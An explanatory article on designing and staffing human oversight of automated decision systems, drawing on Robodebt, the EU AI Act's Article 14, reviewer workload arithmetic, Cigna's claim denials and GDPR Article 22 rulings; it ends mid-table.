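The department had compared tax data before, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, obtained payment details from employers. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notifications a week. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

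In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed. Some of them had confirmed their yearly total, as the letter instructed, without being warned that the software would average it. The system also counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match, and sometimes deleted income that people had declared.

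The department would have found the main fault if it had compared a few hundred averaged incomes with actual payslips before it sent the first letter. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the royal commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, the share with stable income over a year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Averaging was therefore wrong for almost everyone the department applied it to. An alarm for drift in the data would probably not have gone off, because casual workers' pay had been about equally irregular since 2008.

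#### Warnings and outcome

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because averages could not prove them, and the department corrected those cases but kept using the method. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the debts were accurate on the available information, although the information itself was the problem.

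In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on them that November, and the Federal Court declared them insufficient. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The inquiry found at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The welfare measures that included Robodebt were supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, including A$475 million in compensation that a judge approved in June 2026 for about 125,000 people.

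The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data sources behind such measures and publish the rules used in automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. According to Services Australia, the department's successor, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

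#### Why a simple rule still matters

*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) explains that people wrote Robodebt's rules and that these were simple enough to make the harm predictable. The system did not learn from data, and software of this kind would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. But its main failure was in its input data. The employers' yearly totals could be accurate and still be irrelevant to what someone earned in a given fortnight. A trained model that received yearly averages in a field meant for fortnightly income would make the same mistake, and its complexity could make the cause harder to find.

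The royal commission's account only partly supports Murray and colleagues, who put much of the blame on the removal of human judgement. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figures when a recipient did not respond. Staff involvement did not make the figures any more suitable. The older reviews were safer because officers could get payment details from employers and check the tax figures against them.

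## Designing the system so that a person can oversee it

Robodebt's manual cases showed that a person in the process prevents harm only if they can notice a problem and act on it. Article 14 of the AI Act treats this first as a design task for the provider, and paragraph 1 expressly includes the system's interface. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks both in the system's intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse includes a tired reviewer at the example lender signing forty refusals in ten minutes, so the software company can't design only for attentive reviewers.

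The European standard meant to add technical detail, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It became public on 7 August 2026, and the comment period ran until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its scope covers every sector (BSI, the British standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework*), so the final text is unlikely to specify how many loan files a reviewer can read in a day. An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, was open for comment until 16 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2025). It offers guidance on human oversight but, like ISO/IEC 42001, no presumption of conformity.

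### What the provider builds in and what it leaves to the deployer

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before release, where technically feasible, identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An instruction to "ensure appropriate human review" would not be enough, because it restates the deployer's duty without identifying a measure.

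The software company can program the system to hold every refusal letter until a reviewer has recorded a decision, and to show which bureau file supplied each fact. The lender can't add these features because it doesn't control the software. Only the lender can send a doubtful file to a second colleague or telephone an applicant, but the company should specify when to do so. For example, it could tell the lender to contact the applicant before refusing if the addresses in the bureau file and the application differ.

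To choose between the two types, the company should ask whether the lender will have the information, staff and time for the measure, and what would happen if nobody carried it out one day. If skipping it once could cause serious harm, the company should build it in. The draft standard's contents list, published by DIN, includes clauses on the conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer and on limits to the risk that remains.

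### Testing the five abilities

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. A tester can check much of this on the screen and in the written procedure, before anyone assesses an individual reviewer. In its guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) recommends that deployers run their own acceptance tests. For the scoring system, a tester could try the following.

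| Ability in Article 14(4) | Test | Sign of a poor design |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Submit an application from a self-employed person, whom the instructions exclude. In a test copy, set missed payments to zero for a whole day | The system scores the application without a warning, or nothing on the screen shows that approvals have jumped |
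| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Open a file and note what appears first. Plant some wrong recommendations in a test copy | "38%, refuse" appears before any evidence, or reviewers accept the planted errors |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Ask a reviewer what 38% means and which fact would change the recommendation | The reviewer thinks it is a mark out of 100, or the system's confidence in its own answer |
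| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve an application that the system recommends refusing, and time it | Approval needs a supervisor's code and a written reason, while refusal takes one click |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Press stop halfway through a batch of 100 applications | Letters already in the queue still go out, or nobody knows who handles the remaining files |

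AESIA proposed the planted errors, a feature it calls a forced error mode. It wants the feature used only in test environments, since in live use someone could act on a deliberate mistake. In its example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark it as an error and enter the correct dose.

Of the five abilities, awareness of automation bias is the hardest to test because the Act requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias. A reviewer can know about it and still follow the system's output. A provider might argue that a warning on the login page is enough. The draft standard has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, so the final version may require more than a warning.

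The test of ability (d) should compare the effort of overriding the system's output with the effort of accepting it. If each override requires a form that takes four minutes to fill in, a reviewer who reads 50 files a day and disagrees with the system on five of them loses 20 minutes a day for doing the job well. The company could instead ask for a one-line reason for every decision, whether the reviewer accepts the output or overrides it.

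### Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping

The Act doesn't define "disregard", "override" or "reverse", but the draft standard has a separate clause for each, and another for the transition to a safe state. At the lender, the ordinary meanings of the words would work out like this:

- A reviewer disregards an output by setting the score aside and judging the application on payslips and bank statements alone.
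- A reviewer overrides an output by changing "refuse" to "approve" before the letter goes out.
- The lender reverses an output when the refusal has already taken effect. It withdraws the letter, makes an offer and corrects any record of the refusal that it passed on to others.
- The system reaches a safe state when it stops scoring, sends no more letters and passes every open application to staff.

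Reversing an output takes the most preparation. The software has to record everything that followed from the output, such as a letter, an entry in the customer's file or a message to another department. If it records only the recommendation, staff must find these consequences themselves.

Switching a system off does not always leave it in a safe state. If an insulin pump shuts down, the patient gets no insulin, which is dangerous after some hours, so a better safe state might be a fixed background dose that a doctor set in advance. In air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues describe basic backup systems that do just enough for all aircraft to land safely as soon as possible. Controllers can also temporarily disable one AI function and return to manual procedures for it while the rest keeps running. The software company should similarly let the lender stop scoring some applicants and not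 others. If the company runs one system for many lenders, each lender needs a stop function that halts only its own use.

Stopping the system also disrupts work, and the design should limit that disruption. AESIA wants every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for the system's work. The lender receives about 240 applications per working day. If its staff can assess 60 a day by hand, a stop that lasts one working week leaves 900 people waiting. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the system, perhaps for too long. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, recommends that designers consider the cost of transferring control and limit the time and interruption involved. It also covers how to test control functions. For the lender,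 a realistic test would include a day of working without the system.

### Review afterwards, alerts and continuous monitoring

The draft standard groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, which differ mainly in when a person looks at the system.

In a retrospective review, a person examines outputs after they have taken effect. An analyst at the lender might read 200 of last month's decisions. The analyst has no time pressure and can spot patterns across cases, but the method suits only decisions the lender can still undo. AESIA does not particularly recommend relying on later correction for high-risk systems because harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse. It usually prefers that a person validate every action, even when there are many.

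One drawback of AESIA's preference is that checking everything leaves less time for each check. If the lender can pay for 2,000 hours of review a year, reviewers have ten minutes for each of the 12,000 recommended refusals, but they would have only two minutes per application if they had to read all 60,000.

With alert-triggered intervention, software picks the cases that need attention. The lender's system could raise an alert when an applicant's name matches more than one bureau file or when a combination of facts was rare in testing. Whether this works better than reading everything depends on the quality of the alert. Assume again that a tenth of the 12,000 recommended refusals are mistaken, and that an alert flags 80% of those 1,200 and 10% of the correct ones:

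flagged files = 0.8 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 10,800 = 960 + 1,080 = 2,040

Reviewers would now have almost an hour per file. If the extra time let them catch 80% of the mistakes in those files, they would correct 768 refusals. If they read all 12,000 files and caught half of the mistakes, they would correct 600. But if the alert flagged only 40% of the mistaken refusals, reviewers would correct only 384, and 720 people would receive a mistaken refusal that nobody had read. Under these assumptions, the alert has to flag at least 62.5% of the mistakes to be worth using.

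Alerts also catch only the kinds of failure that someone anticipated. Article 22 of the GDPR may still require a person to consider each refusal, so the lender should use alerts to decide how much time to spend on each file, not which files to skip.

In continuous monitoring, a person watches the system as it works and can step in at any moment. In Gaube and colleagues' example, air traffic controllers compare the AI's conflict warnings and predicted flight paths with their instruments and with what pilots usually do. This knowledge can help them notice a failure for which nobody wrote an alert. However, people are poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive watching. Controllers also direct traffic, which probably helps them stay alert. An employee who watches a screen of approval figures all day has no such task, so the lender would do better to combine an automatic alert on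 the daily approval rate with a monthly review of a sample.

### When people cannot react in time

Continuous monitoring and alerts prevent harm only if people can respond before it happens. The draft standard has clauses on the "reaction timeframe" and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The provider has to compare the time until harm occurs with the time a response takes:

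response time = raise the alarm + notice it + understand it + decide + act

AESIA's guide gives the example of an insulin pump that proposes the next dose from the patient's blood values. A doctor validates or adjusts the dose before the patient administers it, so reaction time isn't a problem, and AESIA gives no figures for it.

Suppose a hospital uses an automatic insulin pump that staff can stop from a control desk. A faulty sensor reports high blood sugar, and the pump starts to deliver far too much insulin, which can harm the patient within 5 minutes. (The figures are invented, and real insulin acts more slowly.) The system takes 1 minute to raise an alarm, and a nurse takes 3 minutes to notice it, 2 to check the patient, 1 to decide and 1 to stop the pump. The total is 8 minutes, which is 3 minutes too late even though the nurse made no mistake.

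A louder alarm might cut the time to notice it from 3 minutes to 1, but the total would still be 6 minutes. Even an average response of 4 minutes would not be safe if one response in five took longer than 5 minutes. The provider therefore has to build in an automatic dose limit, so that the pump never delivers more than a set amount in any half hour, whatever the system calculates. Recital 73 of the Act covers this kind of measure when it mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

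A doctor still sets the limit for each patient, and staff investigate whenever the pump reaches it. The limit does not protect against the opposite fault, such as a blocked tube that delivers too little insulin. Blood sugar then rises over hours, so an 8-minute response is fast enough. The provider should therefore compare the times for each hazard separately, because one device may need an automatic limit for one fault and an alarm for another.

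Real insulin pumps work differently from AESIA's. Gaube and colleagues describe systems that adjust background insulin on their own, often while the user is asleep, and rely on the user to start mealtime doses. The patient, a parent or a school nurse usually oversees the pump in real time and can override a suggested dose or switch to manual mode. Clinicians typically review the data every three months. If a doctor had to approve every adjustment, the patient would lose the automatic overnight adjustments that make these pumps useful. Gaube and colleagues list risks including alarm fatigue and trusting the device over physical symptoms such as shakiness.

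The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no human oversight requirement, as Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* points out. For a pump that counts as high-risk, the explicit oversight duty therefore comes from the AI Act.

### Two reviewers for remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as faces with a reference database. A football stadium might use one to look for banned fans. In addition to Article 14's other requirements, Article 14(5) says that a deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

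The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. AESIA instead distinguishes searches of a whole population from searches of a limited group. This could mislead providers because the Act sets no minimum database size. A stadium that searches for 200 banned fans is still identifying people remotely.

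Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or removal from the country. The other oversight duties in Article 14 still apply.

A second reviewer helps more when their judgment is independent of the first's. Suppose the stadium's system produces 1,000 false matches over several seasons, and each reviewer fails to catch 30% of them. About 90 would get past both reviewers if their errors were independent, but 300 would if the second always repeated the first's decision.

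| Arrangement | False matches that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 |
| Two independent reviewers (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%) | 90 |
| The second reviewer always copies the first | 300 |
| The second reviewer copies the first half the time | 195 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements, and two confirmations are enough | 216 |

The last arrangement lets through more than twice as many false matches as two independent reviewers do, because each false match has another chance to get a second confirmation. If the reviewers disagree, the stadium should take no action.

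Even two reviewers who never speak to each other may together miss more than 9% of false matches, because some pairs of faces are hard for everyone. If half of the false matches are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are lookalikes and each reviewer misses 50%, each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but the two together miss 13%. Adding a second reviewer also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, the two together reject 19%.

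The software can protect independence by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded one. It could also hide the system's similarity score, which might sway both reviewers in the same direction, and mix in pairs known not to match. The draft standard has clauses on mechanisms for reviewer independence and on technical means to prevent the release of unreviewed matches. In the stadium, stewards would receive no alert until both reviewers had entered their confirmations. The related draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers records of the people involved in each review.

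Two reviewers may also each assume that the other will be careful. Gaube and colleagues found this risk, diffusion of responsibility, when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, and concluded that the overseers needed clearer roles and accountability. Requiring each reviewer to note which facial features support the match would at least show who had checked the match.

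### What research says about interfaces

Interfaces can lead overseers to do the wrong job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with a total of 12 people who had experience marking student work in computer science or psychology. The researchers gave them a sample solution and 20 minutes to check an OpenAI model's marks on 82 answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

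Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary set of exam answers and brought back old habits. On reflection, the groups preferred to check only a selection, such as answers given zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students just below the pass mark.

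Participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two of the four groups left out the option to accept or reject each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One group separated finding errors from correcting them, so that overseers would not return to marking. Several groups wanted to see how certain the AI was. Faas and colleagues suggest that the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise might give a better sense of its strengths and weaknesses than a figure for each answer.

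Removing the "accept" button would suit an overseer who acts as a switch, like the lender's risk manager, but not a reviewer who has to sign each refusal. Faas and colleagues offer their twelve recommendations as points for designers to weigh, and warn that some conflict with others. For example, a counter of unchecked answers gives feedback but may lead overseers to check everything again. Some participants wanted to discuss marks with a chatbot that had a human name and appearance, which might make the work more pleasant but also increase bias.

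The workshops were small, participants were aged 20 to 32, and they produced paper designs, so the results can't show that these interfaces help people catch more errors. Some participants wanted to review the AI's least confident answers first, but a system can be highly confident in a wrong answer. The woman whose bureau file contains a stranger's missed payments would not be near the top of such a list, because the formula doesn't account for the chance that the number two is wrong.

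One participant felt guilty about lowering marks that the AI had set too high. Another looked for students who were about to fail unfairly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. People may therefore correct mistakes more readily when the correction is in the person's favour. The lender's interface builds in this bias by showing reviewers only refusals, so they never see applicants whom the system wrongly approved and who may end up with debts they can't repay. Adding some recommended approvals to the reviewers' files would help.

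### Where explanations help and where they fail

Participants also asked for explanations of how the AI had reached its marks, and Article 14(4)(c) mentions "interpretation tools and methods". Gaube and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, conclude that explanations and transparency have limited effects and do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. In one study they cite, from 2023, doctors who were not specialists in reviewing X-rays benefited from correct advice with explanations. In another, from 2024, explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect advice in a personnel selection task, which matters because an overseer is there mainly for the cases where the advice is wrong.

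The loan example suggests one reason. In the toy formula, the woman's debts add 0.9 to z and the two missed payments add 1.6, so an accurate explanation would list missed payments as the main reason for the recommendation. But it would not show whose payments they were, and a reviewer who finds the reason sensible may become more confident in a wrong refusal.

AESIA recommends counterfactuals, which show what would have to be different for the output to change. With one missed payment instead of two, the woman's estimate would fall from 38% to 21%, and the system would recommend approval. This is more useful because the reviewer can see which fact to check, but checking it requires information from outside the formula.

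Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring requires the overseer to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. In the woman's case, the screen should place the identifying details from the bureau file beside those on her application and highlight any differences, because a reviewer with ten minutes won't search a third tab for them. The reviewer must also know that a different address can mean a different person, and have the authority and time to call the woman.

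Before release, the software company can test whether its explanations help reviewers catch errors. It can give two groups of reviewers the same files with planted errors and show the explanations to only one group. If that group doesn't catch more of the errors, the company should use the screen space for the bureau details instead.

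## Giving the people who oversee the system skill, time and authority

The software company can place the bureau's details beside the application, but the lender decides who reads them, how many files that person gets in a day and what happens to someone who disagrees with the score. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers, such as the lender, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

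The word "necessary" leaves the amounts open. The Act sets no staffing ratio or minimum time per case, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The lender may therefore employ two full-time reviewers or ten part-time ones, but it can't leave the job unassigned. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight does not happen incidentally, so an organisation has to designate particular people for it. A credit department that reviews refusals "as a team" without naming the reviewers has not done that.

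### Showing that reviewers are able and free to disagree

Reviewers at the lender have to judge both whether an applicant can repay, which is ordinary credit work, and whether a particular score deserves trust. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers both skills in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether they know basic statistics and which factors the algorithm takes into account. The regulator adds that evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the decision itself, and that a team can divide the work if nobody has both skills.

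A trial is the best evidence of a reviewer's competence, and much better than a job title. The lender can remove the scores from 30 old applications, have the reviewer decide them, and compare the decisions with those of experienced credit officers. It can then show the reviewer a few scored files and ask which fact in each would change the recommendation.

AESIA recommends training plans that cover the system's design, its interface and the organisation's risk management, followed by an assessment of what people have learned. Under the more specific Dutch draft, reviewers should learn how often the algorithm makes mistakes, how to recognise a probable one and how to reject its output. They should also learn about the opposite of automation bias, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust a system that is more accurate than they are. Trainers should not present the algorithm as infallible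 or steer reviewers towards the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers. The draft cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its staff so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. An attendance list is poor proof that people have learned this. Marked test answers are better, especially if the file also shows what the lender did about people who failed.

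Staff may be reluctant to overrule a system even when they have the authority to do so. When Polish job centres introduced an algorithm that assigned profiles to unemployed people, the rules allowed staff to change the profiles, but they were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change. The trainer, who had helped to design the tool, warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm.

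Even without threats, the lender could discourage reviewers from overruling the system. If a reviewer approves an applicant against the recommendation and the borrower defaults, the loss is recorded beside the reviewer's name, whereas a mistaken refusal leaves no such trace. A reviewer appraised on visible mistakes is therefore safest agreeing with the system. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends that organisations allow reviewers to overrule the algorithm and not punish them for mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work. The lender could follow this by judging whether a reviewer examined the right documents and gave a sensible reason, rather than whether a particular borrower repaid.

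Good evidence that reviewers have authority would be a written power to approve a loan without a supervisor's consent, along with examples of overrides that were not reversed. If reviewers override none of 12,000 recommendations, the written power probably has little effect in practice. A high number of overrides does not prove that reviewers change the right decisions, which has to be measured separately.

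Support covers the people and conditions around the reviewer. At the lender, it would include an analyst who can answer questions about the score, a colleague to consult on doubtful files, and someone to approach in confidence about pressure from management. The Dutch draft also mentions the mental load of repeatedly making decisions with serious consequences for other people. Rosters and records of how colleagues resolved difficult cases are better evidence of support than a telephone number on the intranet.

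Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct and the intention to do the job properly. The first two correspond roughly to authority and competence, but Article 26(2) does not mention self-control or intention. An exhausted reviewer lacks self-control in this sense, and a bored or frightened one may lack the intention. Both conditions depend heavily on workload, which the lender can calculate in advance.

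### How many reviewers the lender needs

Suppose the lender times its reviewers on practice files, as the Dutch regulator suggests, and finds that a careful review of a recommended refusal takes 15 minutes on average.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Compare identity details in the application and the bureau file | 2 |
| Read payslips and bank statements | 5 |
| Check the facts that count most towards the recommendation | 3 |
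| Telephone the applicant (15 minutes, in one case out of five) | 3 |
| Decide and write down the reason | 2 |

The yearly workload is then:

12,000 refusals × 15 minutes = 180,000 minutes = 3,000 hours

After holidays and sick leave, a full-time employee who works 220 eight-hour days a year works 1,760 hours. If 15% of that goes on training, meetings and breaks, about 1,500 hours remain for reading files. The lender needs two full-time reviewers.

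Now suppose it has budgeted for half a post, or 750 hours. Each case gets:

750 hours × 60 / 12,000 = 3.75 minutes

Comparing identity details and checking the main facts would take five minutes, so a reviewer would not have time to finish the two steps most likely to reveal that missed payments on a woman's record belong to a stranger. Telling reviewers to "review carefully" would not give them more time. Providing the missing 2,250 hours would cost €90,000 a year at an assumed €40 an hour, or €1.50 for each of the 60,000 applications. If that would cancel out the system's expected savings, the business case relied on reviews that staff would not have time to do.

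Two reviewers are also barely enough. At this pace each can read about 27 files per day at work, and the lender receives 48 recommended refusals per working day. If one reviewer is ill for two weeks, roughly 207 files pile up. Once that reviewer returns, the two can clear fewer than seven of these a day on top of the new ones, so the backlog lasts more than six weeks. The easiest way to shorten it is to spend less time on each file, and the software would not prevent that. The lender should therefore train at least one more person who can step in.

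The 15 minutes are the lender's own figure, not a legal standard. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the right amount of time depends on the context, but it asks how many decisions reviewers assess each day and whether they have a target to meet. Time helps only if reviewers can use it to check facts outside the score.

### The Cigna claims

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large health insurer, used software called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. If they did not match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds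 on each.

At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor refused around 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that colleagues signed off on claims in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

Cigna replied that the tool checked whether doctors had submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures, and that it was meant to pay doctors faster. The company said the tool was simple sorting technology and not AI. It also said that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment, and that Cigna told doctors how to resubmit a claim or appeal.

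This answer is partly persuasive, because if a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the file for ten minutes may reach the same result. An insurer could defend a rule that was openly automated and easy to appeal. But Cigna's process attached a doctor's signature to each refusal, and many American states require a doctor to review claims before an insurer refuses them on medical grounds. Although the patients had already been treated, a refusal could leave them with the bill.

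Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less than Cigna's reply implies, because a fixed list can produce an automated refusal as easily as a trained model can. The lender's 3.75 minutes are almost 190 times as long as 1.2 seconds, but they would still be too short for the checks its reviewers need to make.

### When a decision is "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

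Article 22 therefore does not apply to a decision if a person is really involved before it is made. Human intervention afterwards is a safeguard for automated decisions that are permitted. The lender relies on involvement beforehand for the 12,000 recommended refusals among its 60,000 applications. The 48,000 approvals go out without a signature and lead to contracts, so they are probably automated decisions, for which the lender needs an exception and a way for people to object. Few people contest an approval, although some may later regret not doing so.

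Under European guidelines, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes as its starting point, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

#### SCHUFA

In the *SCHUFA* case, a German lender refused someone a loan because of a low score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied the score and its customers made the decisions.

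On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to, because it had never seen the calculation. Article 22 can therefore apply even though a person takes the final decision, according to a document of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal.

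The example lender runs its scoring system itself, so it can't say a separate bureau is responsible for the score. If its reviewers confirm 11,990 of 12,000 recommended refusals, an applicant could argue that the outcome depends almost entirely on the score. The lender's best reply would be that the reviewers had other information and used it. The court in *SCHUFA* did not decide how much independent review is enough, because the lenders in that case mostly followed the score.

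Authorities have applied Article 22 to several other credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit scoring indicators. It also mentions a Berlin judgment of August 2026 that upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

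#### Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted that Uber's risk team in Kraków made those decisions, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the team had, and the drivers had had no real opportunity to discuss the accusations with the team.

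In the Ola case, the court found that fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which influenced the work offered to drivers, also involved automated decisions. Ola and Uber both had to disclose more about how their systems worked. Uber did not disclose enough, and a district court later ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*. Uber had argued that further disclosure would reveal trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

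Like any organisation that relies on human review, the lender should be able to prove who the reviewers were, what they were qualified to judge and which documents they opened. A policy stating that "specialists review all cases" would not have been enough in Uber's case.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reached a similar conclusion about other drivers in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to PPC Land, the regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human assessment, and that Uber did not inform drivers adequately. Uber is appealing.

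Uber disputes some important facts. It told Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivation, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If Uber is right about the numbers, they may affect the size of the fine. They matter less for the temporary suspensions, where the dispute is mainly about when human review should happen. Uber points to its human reviews and drivers' chance to object, while the regulator holds that a person should have looked at the case before the driver lost income. A later review can shorten the harm, but it doesn't change the fact that the original suspension was automated.

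### Dutch, British and Californian tests

The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, adopted the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists the guidance's requirements, including AI literacy, manageable workloads, genuine authority, training and monitoring of how often reviewers override the system. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the regulator acknowledges that the guidance does not explain when an outcome counts as a "decision" under Article 22 or when it affects someone significantly.

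According to its consultation draft, reviewers should be able to consider circumstances that the algorithm leaves out. In one example, software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the assessor sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer who has only the algorithm's data and cannot obtain more may be unable to contribute meaningfully. The regulator also warns that requests for extra information can burden the person concerned, and that human judgement has its own biases.

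The UK has written the test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, reviewers need training, and designing an automated system does not count as involvement in its decisions. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), the consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO planned final guidance for the summer and a statutory code that was not expected to take effect before 2027.

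The British reform changed the consequence of failing the test for meaningful human involvement more than the test itself. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on recruitment, explains that employers may choose between consistent human involvement and automated decisions with safeguards. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use special categories of personal data.

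Employers do not always know whether their hiring decisions involve real human oversight or are solely automated. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026) reports that the ICO contacted more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on recruitment tools, without effective human oversight. An employer that mistakes a cursory check for real involvement will probably not offer the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

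California's definition of human involvement is the most compact. Regulations under the state's consumer privacy law cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including lending and hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy rules cover, so many California lenders will not have to apply this test to their loan files.

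| | EU, with Dutch guidance | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
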